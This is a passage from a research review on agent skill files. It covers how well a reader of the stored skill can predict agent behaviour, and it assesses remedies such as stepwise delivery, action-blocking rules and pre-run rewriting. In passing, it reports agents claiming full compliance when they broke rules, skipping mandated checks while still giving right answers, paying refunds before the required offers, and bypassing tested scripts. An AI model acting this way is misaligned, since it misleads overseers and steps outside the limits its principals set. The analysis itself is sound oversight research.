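If the analyzer is sound and the harness works correctly, these measures would prevent any action outside the declared list. That is valuable for security, but it only limits what the agent can do. The migration skill has to declare that it changes the structure of a database, and the same permission would presumably cover deleting a column as well as adding one. The proof wouldn't show that the agent makes a backup, makes it before the change, or runs the script at all, since an agent that does nothing also stays within the limit. Metere also notes that the proof doesn't prevent the model from revealing sensitive information in an ordinary message, or a person from approving an action they should have refused.

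The argument for the guarantee also has a gap. Metere defines containment to include the calls a model requests, even those the harness refuses. A gate can refuse a request but can't stop the model from making it, so the argument supports only the narrower claim that the agent never carries out an undeclared action.

The published software is weaker than the theory. By default, it searches scripts for known text patterns instead of using abstract interpretation, so it can miss effects that nobody has written a pattern for. It also tries sequences of calls one by one. With ten capabilities, there are about 214 million sequences of eight calls, so this method could not handle the 100 calls in Metere's example, which uses a more powerful solver. The software passes its author's 53 tests, but these don't establish that the analyzer is sound.

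### Prose that decides when a script runs

The migration skill mixes prose with a script, scripts/backup.sh. *SkillSpec* (2026) points out that such a skill's procedure may be spread over written instructions, code snippets and separate scripts, so a reader has to check all of them and may find that they don't match.

Most public skills contain little code of this kind. *From Registry to Repository* found a scripts folder in 14.4% of the skills in central collections and 8.4% of those people kept for their own use. Even when a skill includes scripts, agents may not run them, and an agent may write its own command when a tested script is available.

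In a mixed skill, the conditions are usually harder to predict than the commands. "Run scripts/backup.sh unless the database contains only test data" names an exact command, but the model has to decide what counts as test data, and agents often treat a precondition as met when it isn't. The skill's author could move the condition into the script, for example by having it skip the backup only if the database's name begins with "test_". That rule is cruder than good judgment by the model, but a reader can predict its result from the name alone.

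An author can also enforce the order of the steps in code. Suppose a new script, scripts/migrate.sh, makes the backup, does the dry run, and applies the change only if both succeed. An agent that uses the script can't do these steps in the wrong order. If it forgets to run the script, the database stays unchanged, which is much safer than a migration without a backup.

The agent can still avoid the script by sending its own command to the database if the harness gives it the permissions to do so. A reader won't find those permissions in either the prose or the code.

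## What can a reader predict from the skill store alone?

Suppose a person has read every file in a company's skill store and learns that the agent is about to add a column to the customer table. She could write down the probability that the agent will carry out each of the six steps in the migration skill, and later compare her estimates with the trajectory. Most research on skills records what agents do, so a different experiment is needed to test whether someone who had read the files would have expected it.

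### A fair test

Weather forecasters often score a forecast by its squared error, and the same method works here. If pᵢ is the probability that the reader gives to step i, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent carried out the step and 0 if it did not, her score over N steps is

score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose the agent carries out 62% of a skill's steps, which is close to the average for the better models once they have opened a skill. A reader who trusts the file completely gives every step a probability of 1. Her squared error is 0 on the steps the agent completes and 1 on the 38% it omits, so it averages 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 0.5 every time. A reader who gives every step a probability of 0.62 has an average squared error of 0.62 × 0.38² + 0.38 × 0.62², or about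 0.24.

The reader who answers 0.62 does better, but she could make the same forecast without opening the skill. Reading the text improves her score only if it helps her predict which steps the agent will carry out. Suppose the agent does each of three steps (applying the change, running the tests and reporting the outcome) in 90% of runs, but each of the other three (making the backup, doing the dry run and updating CHANGES.md) in only 34%. The average is still 62%, and a reader who knew the rate for each step would score 0.16.

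Even that improvement might have little to do with the skill. Agents usually run tests and report the results anyway, so a reader who saw only the user's request could guess that those steps were likely. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group of readers who see the request but not the skill. Both groups would answer the same questions, such as "Will the agent write to CHANGES.md?" Some questions should ask about plausible actions that the skill doesn't mention, because otherwise the questions would reveal the procedure. The difference between the two groups' scores would measure how much the skill helps readers predict what the agent does. A third group could see records of the agent's earlier migrations instead of the skill, which would show whether the skill is more useful for prediction than those records.

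The extra questions also matter because a trajectory contains much that the skill file leaves out. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) recorded 144 commands that an agent issued while following 39 skills. Two of the commands appeared verbatim in the skills' text, and about a third were of a kind that never appeared in the text's code. A few questions should also cover order, such as whether the agent will make the backup before the change.

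Researchers would have to take the answers from the trajectory, because agents often claim full compliance in runs where they broke the rules. Mistakes in reading it would also affect the scores. If a judge mislabeled 10% of the steps, a reader who predicted every step correctly would still score 0.10.

A search in October 2026 found no study that ran such a test, with either people or models as readers. The available studies measure some of what readers would need to know, such as how often a skill's instructions apply and whether visible flaws in a file change what the agent does.

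### Most documented behaviors never come up

*Skill Coverage* comes closest to recording the outcomes that the test would score. It used 87 SkillsBench tasks and their 202 skills. A model split the skills into statements of the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that", and people corrected the results, leaving 4,283 statements. One statement requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet.

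Another model then compared the statements with trajectories from five combinations of model and harness, with three runs per task. It counted a behavior as covered if its condition arose, whether or not the agent did what the skill required. For example, an agent that never adds a calculated value to a spreadsheet neither follows nor breaks the rule about formulas, so that behavior is not covered.

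| Model and harness | Tasks solved | Documented behaviors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands | 33.0% | 43.7% |

When a behavior's condition arose, agents satisfied it 73.3% of the time in runs that solved the task and 69.5% of the time in runs that didn't. Overall, an agent using a typical skill satisfies roughly 30% of its documented behaviors, violates about 12%, and never encounters the conditions for the other 57% or so. A reader who expected to see every documented behavior would therefore be wrong about roughly 70% of them.

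Most of those errors are easy to avoid, though, because an agent isn't disobeying a skill when it skips instructions that don't apply to the task. A PDF skill may explain how to extract text, fill in forms and read metadata, but a reader who knows the user only wants the text can ignore the rest. Other conditions are harder to foresee. The migration skill says to read references/rollback.md if a step fails, and nobody can tell from the file whether a step will fail.

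Because the difference between 73.3% and 69.5% is small, learning that a migration succeeded should barely raise a reader's estimate of how closely the agent followed the skill. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of satisfied behaviors was 1.3 points lower in the successful runs.

These rates are higher than the compliance scores of Han and colleagues, probably because *Skill Coverage* kept requirements that an agent would meet without the skill. The rates therefore measure how often an agent's behavior matches the skill's text, whether or not the skill caused that behavior.

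The percentages are also approximate. On a sample of 359 cases, two people agreed on the label (satisfied, violated or not covered) 95.5% of the time, but the model's labels matched the human labels only 81.9% of the time. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Coverage for Claude Opus 4.7 is 38.7% overall, yet in every combination it is at least 42.5% for failed runs and at least 50.2% for successful ones. An overall average can't be lower than both of its parts, so the two calculations must weight or select the runs differently.

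### Contradictions inside a skill

A careful reader may notice inconsistencies among a skill's own files. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, studied how common these inconsistencies are and when they matter. They used software that relies partly on language models to audit 575 skills, then reviewed its findings themselves and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. At least one appeared in 67.4% of the 488 skills from GitHub and 64.4% of the 87 from SkillsBench. Among the GitHub skills, the share was 59.4% for those with only documents and 85.8% for those with scripts or other resources.

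The inconsistencies fall into three groups:

- The skill doesn't match its environment. For example, it may assume software that the computer lacks or link to a page that has moved.
- Two passages disagree. A skill for drawing charts specifies version 6 of the D3 library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another.
- The documents don't match the code. The same chart skill requires the agent to sort the data first, but its example program doesn't sort anything.

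The most common flaw in the SkillsBench skills, accounting for 45.6% of the findings, was a document that described something the code didn't do. The migration skill would have this flaw if SKILL.md described scripts/backup.sh as checking the copy but the script contained no check. Someone who read only SKILL.md would then predict a check that never happens, even if the agent ran the script exactly as instructed.

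Fan and colleagues tested whether such flaws affect results by building 49 tasks, each around one confirmed flaw in a GitHub skill. They then repaired the flaw in a copy of each skill, changing as little else as possible. Three models attempted every task three times with no skill, with the flawed skill and with the repaired one. Programs checked the output, and the table gives the average share of checks passed.

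| Model | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill | Tasks better / same / worse after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30 / 10 / 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 26 / 9 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 13 / 30 / 6 |

All three models did much better with a flawed skill than with none, so a visible contradiction in a skill is a poor reason to expect it to do harm. The benefit of the repair is clear only for Claude Haiku 4.5. If repairs made no difference, a split at least as uneven as its 30 to 9 would occur in about one in a thousand experiments. Splits at least as uneven as those for Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would occur in about 8% and 17% of experiments, respectively.

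Fan and colleagues then paired each run using the flawed skill with one using the repaired skill and traced what the agent did about the flaw.

| What happened with the flawed skill | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw reached the output, and a check failed that passed after the repair | 44 | 35 | 18 | 97 |
| The flaw came into play, but the agent still passed the check | 40 | 33 | 82 | 155 |
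| The check failed with both versions | 40 | 43 | 20 | 103 |
| The agent used the flawed part without effect | 9 | 11 | 19 | 39 |
| The agent read the skill but avoided the flawed part | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |
| The agent never read the skill | 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 |

By this count, the flaw caused a failure in 97 of 441 pairs, or 22%. The researchers had designed the requests to lead the agent to the flaw and made the input large enough that working around the skill would take a lot of work. In ordinary use, many flaws would be in parts of a skill that the task never needs, so the share should be lower.

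Chance may also account for some of the 97 pairs, since each compares single runs. Fan and colleagues looked only at checks connected to the behavior they had repaired, which reduces the role of chance but can't rule it out. They also report that the whole benefit of the repairs comes from these 97 pairs, where the score rose by 0.366 on average. This result is nearly automatic, because they put a pair in this group when the flawed run failed a check that the repaired run passed.

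The kind of flaw made a difference. Of the 97 failures, 41 involved documents that described something the code didn't do. When the documents and code both covered a behavior but disagreed about it, agents still passed in 13 of 18 cases. Incompatible instructions give an agent a reason to investigate, but it may have no reason to doubt a document that describes a nonexistent check in the backup script. The same is probably true of human readers, who would have to compare the documents with the code to find the problem.

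A reader who finds the flaw still can't tell from the file what the agent will do about it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the check despite the flaw about twice as often as either of the other models. A reader who correctly predicts a pass might still be wrong about how the agent gets there, since agents that recovered spent an average of 12.3 turns, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path before correcting themselves.

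### Defects in the writing

A reader can also judge a skill file before anyone runs it by checking it against advice for skill authors. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) collected 26 recommendations from 29 online guides and defined a defect, or "skill smell", for each one. (Programmers use "code smell" for a feature of a program that suggests a deeper problem.) Their detector found an average of 10.5 defects per file in 238 SKILL.md files from popular repositories, and only one file had none.

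This is less serious than it sounds, because 20 of the 26 defects are omissions, such as the lack of a worked example, a decision tree or a point at which the agent asks a person for feedback. A skill for a simple job may not need any of these. The most common defect, found in 94% of the files, is that nothing discourages the agent from skipping steps. That might explain some skipped steps, but nearly every file has the defect, so a reader can't use it to tell which skills agents will follow.

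The rates for individual defects are also doubtful. Two of the researchers labeled a random sample of 53 files by hand. The detector's F1 score on these files was 0.78, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. The researchers found that 57% of the sampled files failed to highlight important warnings, but the detector reported this defect in 81% of the full set. For files that lacked a needed output template, the figures were 57% by hand and 25% by the detector. Sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large.

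Hong and colleagues didn't run any agents, and they write that the direct impact of these defects on performance "remains an open question". They base their case that the defects matter on research about similar problems in other prompts. Testing their effect directly would require removing one defect at a time and rerunning the same tasks, as Fan and colleagues did with contradictions.

Some of the defects might make an agent easier to predict. The detector found that 62% of the files prescribed an exact series of commands, which the guides discourage because it leaves the agent little room to adapt. An agent that obeyed such a file would do almost exactly what a reader expected. The study doesn't measure whether agents obey exact commands more often than general instructions.

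### Predicting whether a skill will help

A reader could also try to predict only whether a skill will improve the agent's results. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, using GPT-5.4 in place of a human reader. Five models wrote skills from records of six agents' earlier work on tasks such as editing spreadsheets and fixing software. The researchers measured how much each skill helped the agent whose work it came from. They then showed GPT-5.4 two skills written for the same agent and the same kind of task, and asked which would lead to better performance.

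GPT-5.4 chose the better skill in 46.4% of 151 pairs, about as often as a coin toss would. Some pairs were probably impossible to judge, because the skills' measured effects differed by little more than half a percentage point, and chance could easily reverse a difference that small. But GPT-5.4 did even worse on pairs where one skill beat the other by at least 5 points, picking the better one only 15.8% of the time.

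GPT-5.4 chose correctly on only 15.8% of those pairs, so the opposite choices would have been right about 84% of the time. The exact rate is uncertain, since 15.8% could mean as few as 3 pairs out of 19, and the same skill can appear in several pairs. Still, the result suggests that the texts contained evidence about the skills' usefulness and that the model judged them by the wrong features.

One pair of spreadsheet skills shows what those features might be. The more useful skill included a warning about a specific failure, that some programs don't evaluate formulas, and an instruction to calculate the values beforehand. The less useful one contained general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding". Numbering and layout seem to matter much less. Huang and colleagues rewrote a skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose, and found no significant difference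 between the formats for any of the six agents.

They then had GPT-5.4 compare more and less useful skills to identify what distinguished them. Three qualities held up in testing. The more useful skills explained how failures happen, gave specific actions, and listed dangerous actions to avoid. When told to score these qualities, GPT-5.4 picked the more useful skill in 73.8% of the same 151 pairs. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers developed and tested the criteria on overlapping sets of skills. Better evidence comes from new skills that models wrote to meet the criteria. These raised performance in all nine combinations of agent and task type, by 1.55 points on average, whereas skills written to meet general criteria such as clarity, completeness and tone lowered it by 0.59 points.

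Scores for writing quality did no better on skills from actual companies. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2026) scored skills in two ways, with about fifty fixed rules and with a model that judged qualities such as clear instructions and good examples. Each skill's benefit was measured by running agents with and without it. Across 62 skills, the rank correlation with measured benefit was −0.02 for the rules and −0.03 for the model's ratings. The 95% intervals run from about −0.27 to 0.23, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one isn't. On a wider set of 145 skills, the rule-based scores had a standard deviation of only 4.9 points out of 100, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The two kinds of score had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other on that set.

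By contrast, *SkillEval* (2026) reports that its quality scores are "strongly associated" with how much skills help. Its researchers score four separate aspects of a document, so the disagreement may come from different definitions of quality. The experiment by Huang and colleagues also suggests this, because the same model went from useless to fairly accurate when it looked for different things in the text.

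No score based on a skill's text alone can be right for every agent, however. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, gave the same skills to nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, the skills raised the pass rate for some combinations and lowered it for others. Chance probably produced some of these reversals, but the trajectories showed that they also occurred because some agents struggled to carry out procedures that others managed. A reader can't foresee this without knowing which model and harness will use the skill.

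Cheng and colleagues improved their predictions somewhat by comparing each skill's text with a task's individual operations instead of judging only its overall relevance. For 23 tasks that need a single skill, they ranked the original skill and five public alternatives by relevance. They then broke each task into basic operations and ranked the skills again by how many of those operations each one supported. Agents using the top skill from the second ranking had pass rates 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points higher than agents using the top skill from the first, depending on the combination of model and harness. That is about one more task solved out of 23.

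## Can agents be made to keep closer to the text?

A reader might prefer an agent that departs from a skill less often to learning when it will depart. Developers have tried two opposite ways to reduce departures. One is to bind the agent to the text, for example by hiding the third step of the migration skill until the agent has finished the first two. The other is to change the text to fit the task, so that the agent has less reason to depart from it. Both can improve results, but only binding reliably helps a person who has read just the stored file.

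### One step at a time

A simple way to keep an agent to a written procedure is to withhold each step until it has finished the one before. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this on SOP-Bench, a collection of business procedures for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods and vetting corporate customers. In one condition, the agent had the whole procedure in its system prompt. In the other, a server released the same procedure one step at a time, sending the next step only after the agent reported a result. Four open-weight models made 15,475 attempts in 13 business areas, 12 of which count toward the main results.

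The researchers wanted to count a right answer only if the agent had run the procedure. If N is the set of tools that a task's procedure calls for, and C is the set that the agent called, then

coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

A run counts as following the procedure if its coverage is at least 0.5. For example, a migration procedure might have four tools, one each for the backup, the dry run, the change and the tests. An agent that calls only one of the four, the tool for the change, has a coverage of 0.25. Even if the migration is perfect, the run counts as a right answer reached without following the procedure.

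Each model was right in this way in 2.1% to 4.5% of its runs when the whole procedure was in the prompt, and in 0.2% to 0.3% when the model was given one step at a time.

The problem was much larger than these averages suggest in the vetting of corporate customers, where 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came without the prescribed checks. Given the whole procedure at once, DeepSeek V3.2 decided 73 of 90 cases correctly, but in 36 of them it had not run the checks. Given one step at a time, it decided only 35 correctly, all after running the checks. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 39%, but the number of correct answers reached after running the checks barely changed, from 37 to 35. A company that measured only accuracy would conclude that the new method had made the agent much worse.

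Clearer writing may even encourage agents to skip the written procedure. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, Schabert and Peters rewrote informal procedures with exact tool names, decision thresholds and words such as MUST and MAY. Accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of right answers reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They say this is because a precise text lets the model infer the answer without calling the tools.

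The next table shows how each model changed when it received one step at a time instead of the whole procedure.

| Model | Followed the procedure | Followed it and was right | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

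The smallest model, Ministral, benefits most, apparently because it could carry out single steps but struggled to reconstruct the procedure from a long document. Its gain in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The three larger models lose a little accuracy, but more than chance would explain.

### How much of the gain comes from the design

Schabert and Peters acknowledge that some of the improvement is built in, because an agent that must report each step to receive the next can hardly skip to the answer. The threshold of half the expected tools is also lenient. When they required every expected tool instead, the share of runs that followed the procedure fell under step-by-step delivery, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They don't trust that stricter measure either, because the benchmark has no independent list of the tools each task needs. Coverage also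 ignores the order of the calls.

The comparison also favors step-by-step delivery because the researchers found and fixed faults in the procedures by reading records of step-by-step runs, partly on the same tasks they later used for the results. They did not do the same with records of agents that had the whole text.

Schabert and Peters measured order separately, as the share of runs following a procedure that used its most common sequence of calls. The average rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM 5. The other two models gained about 5 points, which could be chance. On dangerous goods, where the steps form a simple list, GLM 5 went from six sequences to one. But Ministral used more sequences than before, even though it followed the procedures more often. A reader could therefore predict which tools it would call, but not in what order.

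### What the agent loses

An agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead. In two areas with branching decisions, video classification and referral abuse detection, the share of runs that followed the procedure and reached the right answer fell by 21.6 and 14.0 points, averaged over the models. The largest gain, 39.8 points, came in an area where agents had often abandoned the full text. Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the server's method resends the growing conversation to the model at every step.

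An agent given one step at a time also loses the chance to work around a bad procedure. Schabert and Peters excluded one area, warehouse inspection, because its barcode tool was broken. The tool decided whether a barcode matched by checking whether the order number was even, which contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek scored 57% with the whole procedure, because it ignored the tool and read the match from the input data. When it got one step at a time, it called the tool as instructed, so a reader of the procedure could have predicted its behavior almost exactly, but its score fell to 45%.

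### Rules that block a step taken too early

A harness can also block only specific mistakes and leave the planning to the agent. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this in a simulated customer-service department. They work for Skilder, whose product they were evaluating. After an outage, the agent had to open a ticket and offer the customer a 30-day extension, then a 50% service credit if the customer declined. It could pay a refund only if the customer declined both.

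In one scenario, the customer turned down the extension and asked for a refund. The agent retrieved the policy in every run, but recorded the required credit offer in only 14 to 20 of 30 runs, depending on how it received its tools. (Some agents may have made the offer in words without recording it, as happened with the extension in an earlier scenario.)

In another scenario, the researchers added a rule that blocked the refund tool until the agent had recorded the earlier steps. Premature refunds fell from 9 of 30 runs to none when the agent had all its tools in a single list, and from 5 to none with Skilder's system. Completely correct runs rose from 20 to 27 of 30 with the single list but went from 25 to 24 with Skilder's system, where the rule blocked a refund in 12 runs and the agent recovered in only 8 of them. Each model had only five runs in each condition, so the differences in completely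 correct runs are uncertain.

Such a rule can stop an agent from paying too early, but it can't make the agent offer the credit. Newer systems try to do both. *MENTOR* (2026) translates a manual into formal logic, checks each proposed tool call against it, and steers the agent toward duties it hasn't yet carried out.

*SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to skill files. A model extracts the steps from the file, identifies their dependencies, and lists the steps that the agent must complete. A program then checks each action before the harness runs it. If the action belongs to a step whose prerequisites are missing, the program blocks it and prompts the agent to plan again. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing. For the migration skill, this could catch both a change made without a backup and a missing entry in CHANGES.md.

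The researchers tested 15 skills that every model had used successfully at least once, in Claude Code and in Codex. The average success rate rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and results varied less between repeated runs. One original failure came from an agent that had solved an economics problem before but sometimes skipped converting its data to the same frequency.

Lu and colleagues measured success, not compliance, so their result doesn't show that closer adherence caused the whole improvement. Their system also gives the agent suggestions and warnings drawn from earlier runs, which aren't in the skill file. When they put all this guidance in the system prompt at the start instead of delivering it step by step, about 10 of the 15 points of improvement remained. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the guidance rather than its timing. A person who has read only SKILL.md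 can't foresee what the added warnings will make the agent do.

Agents follow a skill most closely when its steps are moved into code. In *SIGIL*, agents met 26% to 54% of the applicable requirements when they read the skill file. They met 100% when Claude Opus 5 had turned the file into a program that called the model only where the task needed judgment. Rewording the instructions helped far less. An automatic method that rewrote them to improve compliance raised GPT-4o's compliance from 32.6% to 37.2%.

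### Rewriting the skill before each run

Binding assumes that the text suits the task. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillAligner*, start from the opposite assumption and treat each skill as a draft. Before the agent begins, a model receives the user's request, five skills found by search, and a description of the tools and permissions available. In a single call, it does the following:

1. It identifies the user's goal and firm requirements, keeps the parts of the skills that serve them, and shortens or drops the rest.
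2. It compares the remaining instructions with the available tools. It rewrites those that need a different tool and turns uncertain ones into conditions for the agent to check.
3. It puts the instructions in order, merges duplicates and resolves conflicts.

The result is a short guide with a main route, checks, things to avoid and fallbacks. The agent works from this guide and never sees the original skills.

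In one test, the agent had to buy a product in a simulated online shop for less than $50. One of the original skills assumed that a product has only one option, so the agent selected a 16-pack and left the flavor unset. Another skill told it to pick the closest match to the request, and it bought something over $50. The guide told the agent to complete every required selection and to treat the price limit as a firm requirement.

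The researchers tested three models on household tasks, shopping and questions that require a search. The average score was 40.9% without skills, 47.1% with the original skills and 58.2% with the rewritten guide. A guide written without any skills reached 46.0%, so about 5 of the 17 points came from planning for the task rather than from the skills. The guide also prevented much of the harm that skills can do. With the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, the original skills turned success into failure on 17.9% of the household tasks, compared with 2.2% for the guide. Total token use was 38% lower with the guide than with the original skills, including the tokens used for rewriting.

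This success makes prediction harder for someone who has read only the stored file. That file never changes, so a reader can't tell from it that the agent is working from a different text. Suppose the guide drops two of the six steps in the migration skill, and the agent follows the guide perfectly. A reader who trusted the stored file completely would have a forecast score of 0.33 (2/6), worse than the 0.25 for pure guessing. A reviewer who compared the trajectory with SKILL.md would blame the agent for skipping steps it never saw.

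The method also changes which takes priority when the skill and the user disagree. Li and colleagues rank the user's firm requirements above the skill's instructions. If a user wrote "skip the backup", the guide would presumably omit step 1, and the agent would have no chance to consider why the company might have wanted the backup.

Saving the guide would solve part of the problem. It is short and stays fixed once the run begins, so someone who read it just before the run might predict the agent's actions better than from the original skills. But the researchers didn't measure how closely agents followed it. Each guide also exists only after a request arrives, so it doesn't help an auditor who wants to review the skill store in advance.

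### Corrections that go back into the file

People can also adapt a procedure to agents' needs and keep the revised version where others will read it. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a support agent that asks a human operator for knowledge missing from its runbook, a written guide to handling incidents. The operator decides what to teach the agent.

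Such corrections are easy to lose. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expense policy with a $250 limit. A model turns the policy into a skill, and a developer corrects the skill to specify whether an expense of exactly $250 is within the limit. When the company raises the limit to $300 and the model writes a new skill, the correction disappears.

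The system compares the skill before and after the developer's edits to find what the developer added. Clarifications, exceptions and business rules go into the procedure once a person has approved them. Technical details, such as which service to call, go into a separate file. The model writes the next version of the skill from both documents.

To test this, the researchers regenerated skills for eight workflows, three times each, and had a language model judge whether the new skills were equivalent to the developers' corrected ones. The model accepted 12% with a plain prompt, 29% when it also had the extracted knowledge, and 58% when it had both that knowledge and a set of labels that helped it classify differences. The researchers report this as a rise in the share of equivalent skills from 12% to 58%, but the increase depends heavily on the information given to the judge.

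More usefully, the knowledge extracted earlier covered 79.5% of the new gaps that appeared when the researchers revised the procedures, so developers may be able to avoid repeating most of their corrections. However, Nakayama and colleagues compared skill files and didn't measure how agents behaved with them. A reader of these files would know more about what the company wants, but the experiment doesn't show that agents would do it.

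### Which remedies help a reader

A remedy can make the agent more successful without making the stored text a better guide to its actions, or the reverse.

| Remedy | Stored text as a guide to actions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering one step at a time | Better for which tools the agent calls, less clearly for their order | Better for the smallest model, slightly worse for the others |
| Blocking steps taken too early | Reliable about the blocked order only | Mixed |
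| Checking steps and adding lessons from past runs | Probably better about order, but the file lacks the lessons | Better |
| Rewriting skills before each run | Worse, unless the reader also sees the guide | Better |
| Returning people's corrections to the file | Probably better, but untested | Untested |

Preselecting skills and training agents to choose them can improve both, because the agent more often opens the file the reader expects. Merging overlapping skills and moving steps into code can also improve both, if the merged file keeps the important instructions and the agent calls the code. These judgments about prediction are inferences from what agents did.

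The best choice depends on why someone wants the procedure followed. A shopper mainly wants the right product, so it matters little to her if a model rewrites the instructions. A bank that vets its customers needs the checks themselves, and a right answer without them may be useless. Many skills contain both steps that matter mainly for their result and steps that must be carried out. The migration skill could allow a model to adapt the backup command but forbid it to remove the backup step, and the harness could block any change to the live database until the backup exists. None of these studies tested that combination.
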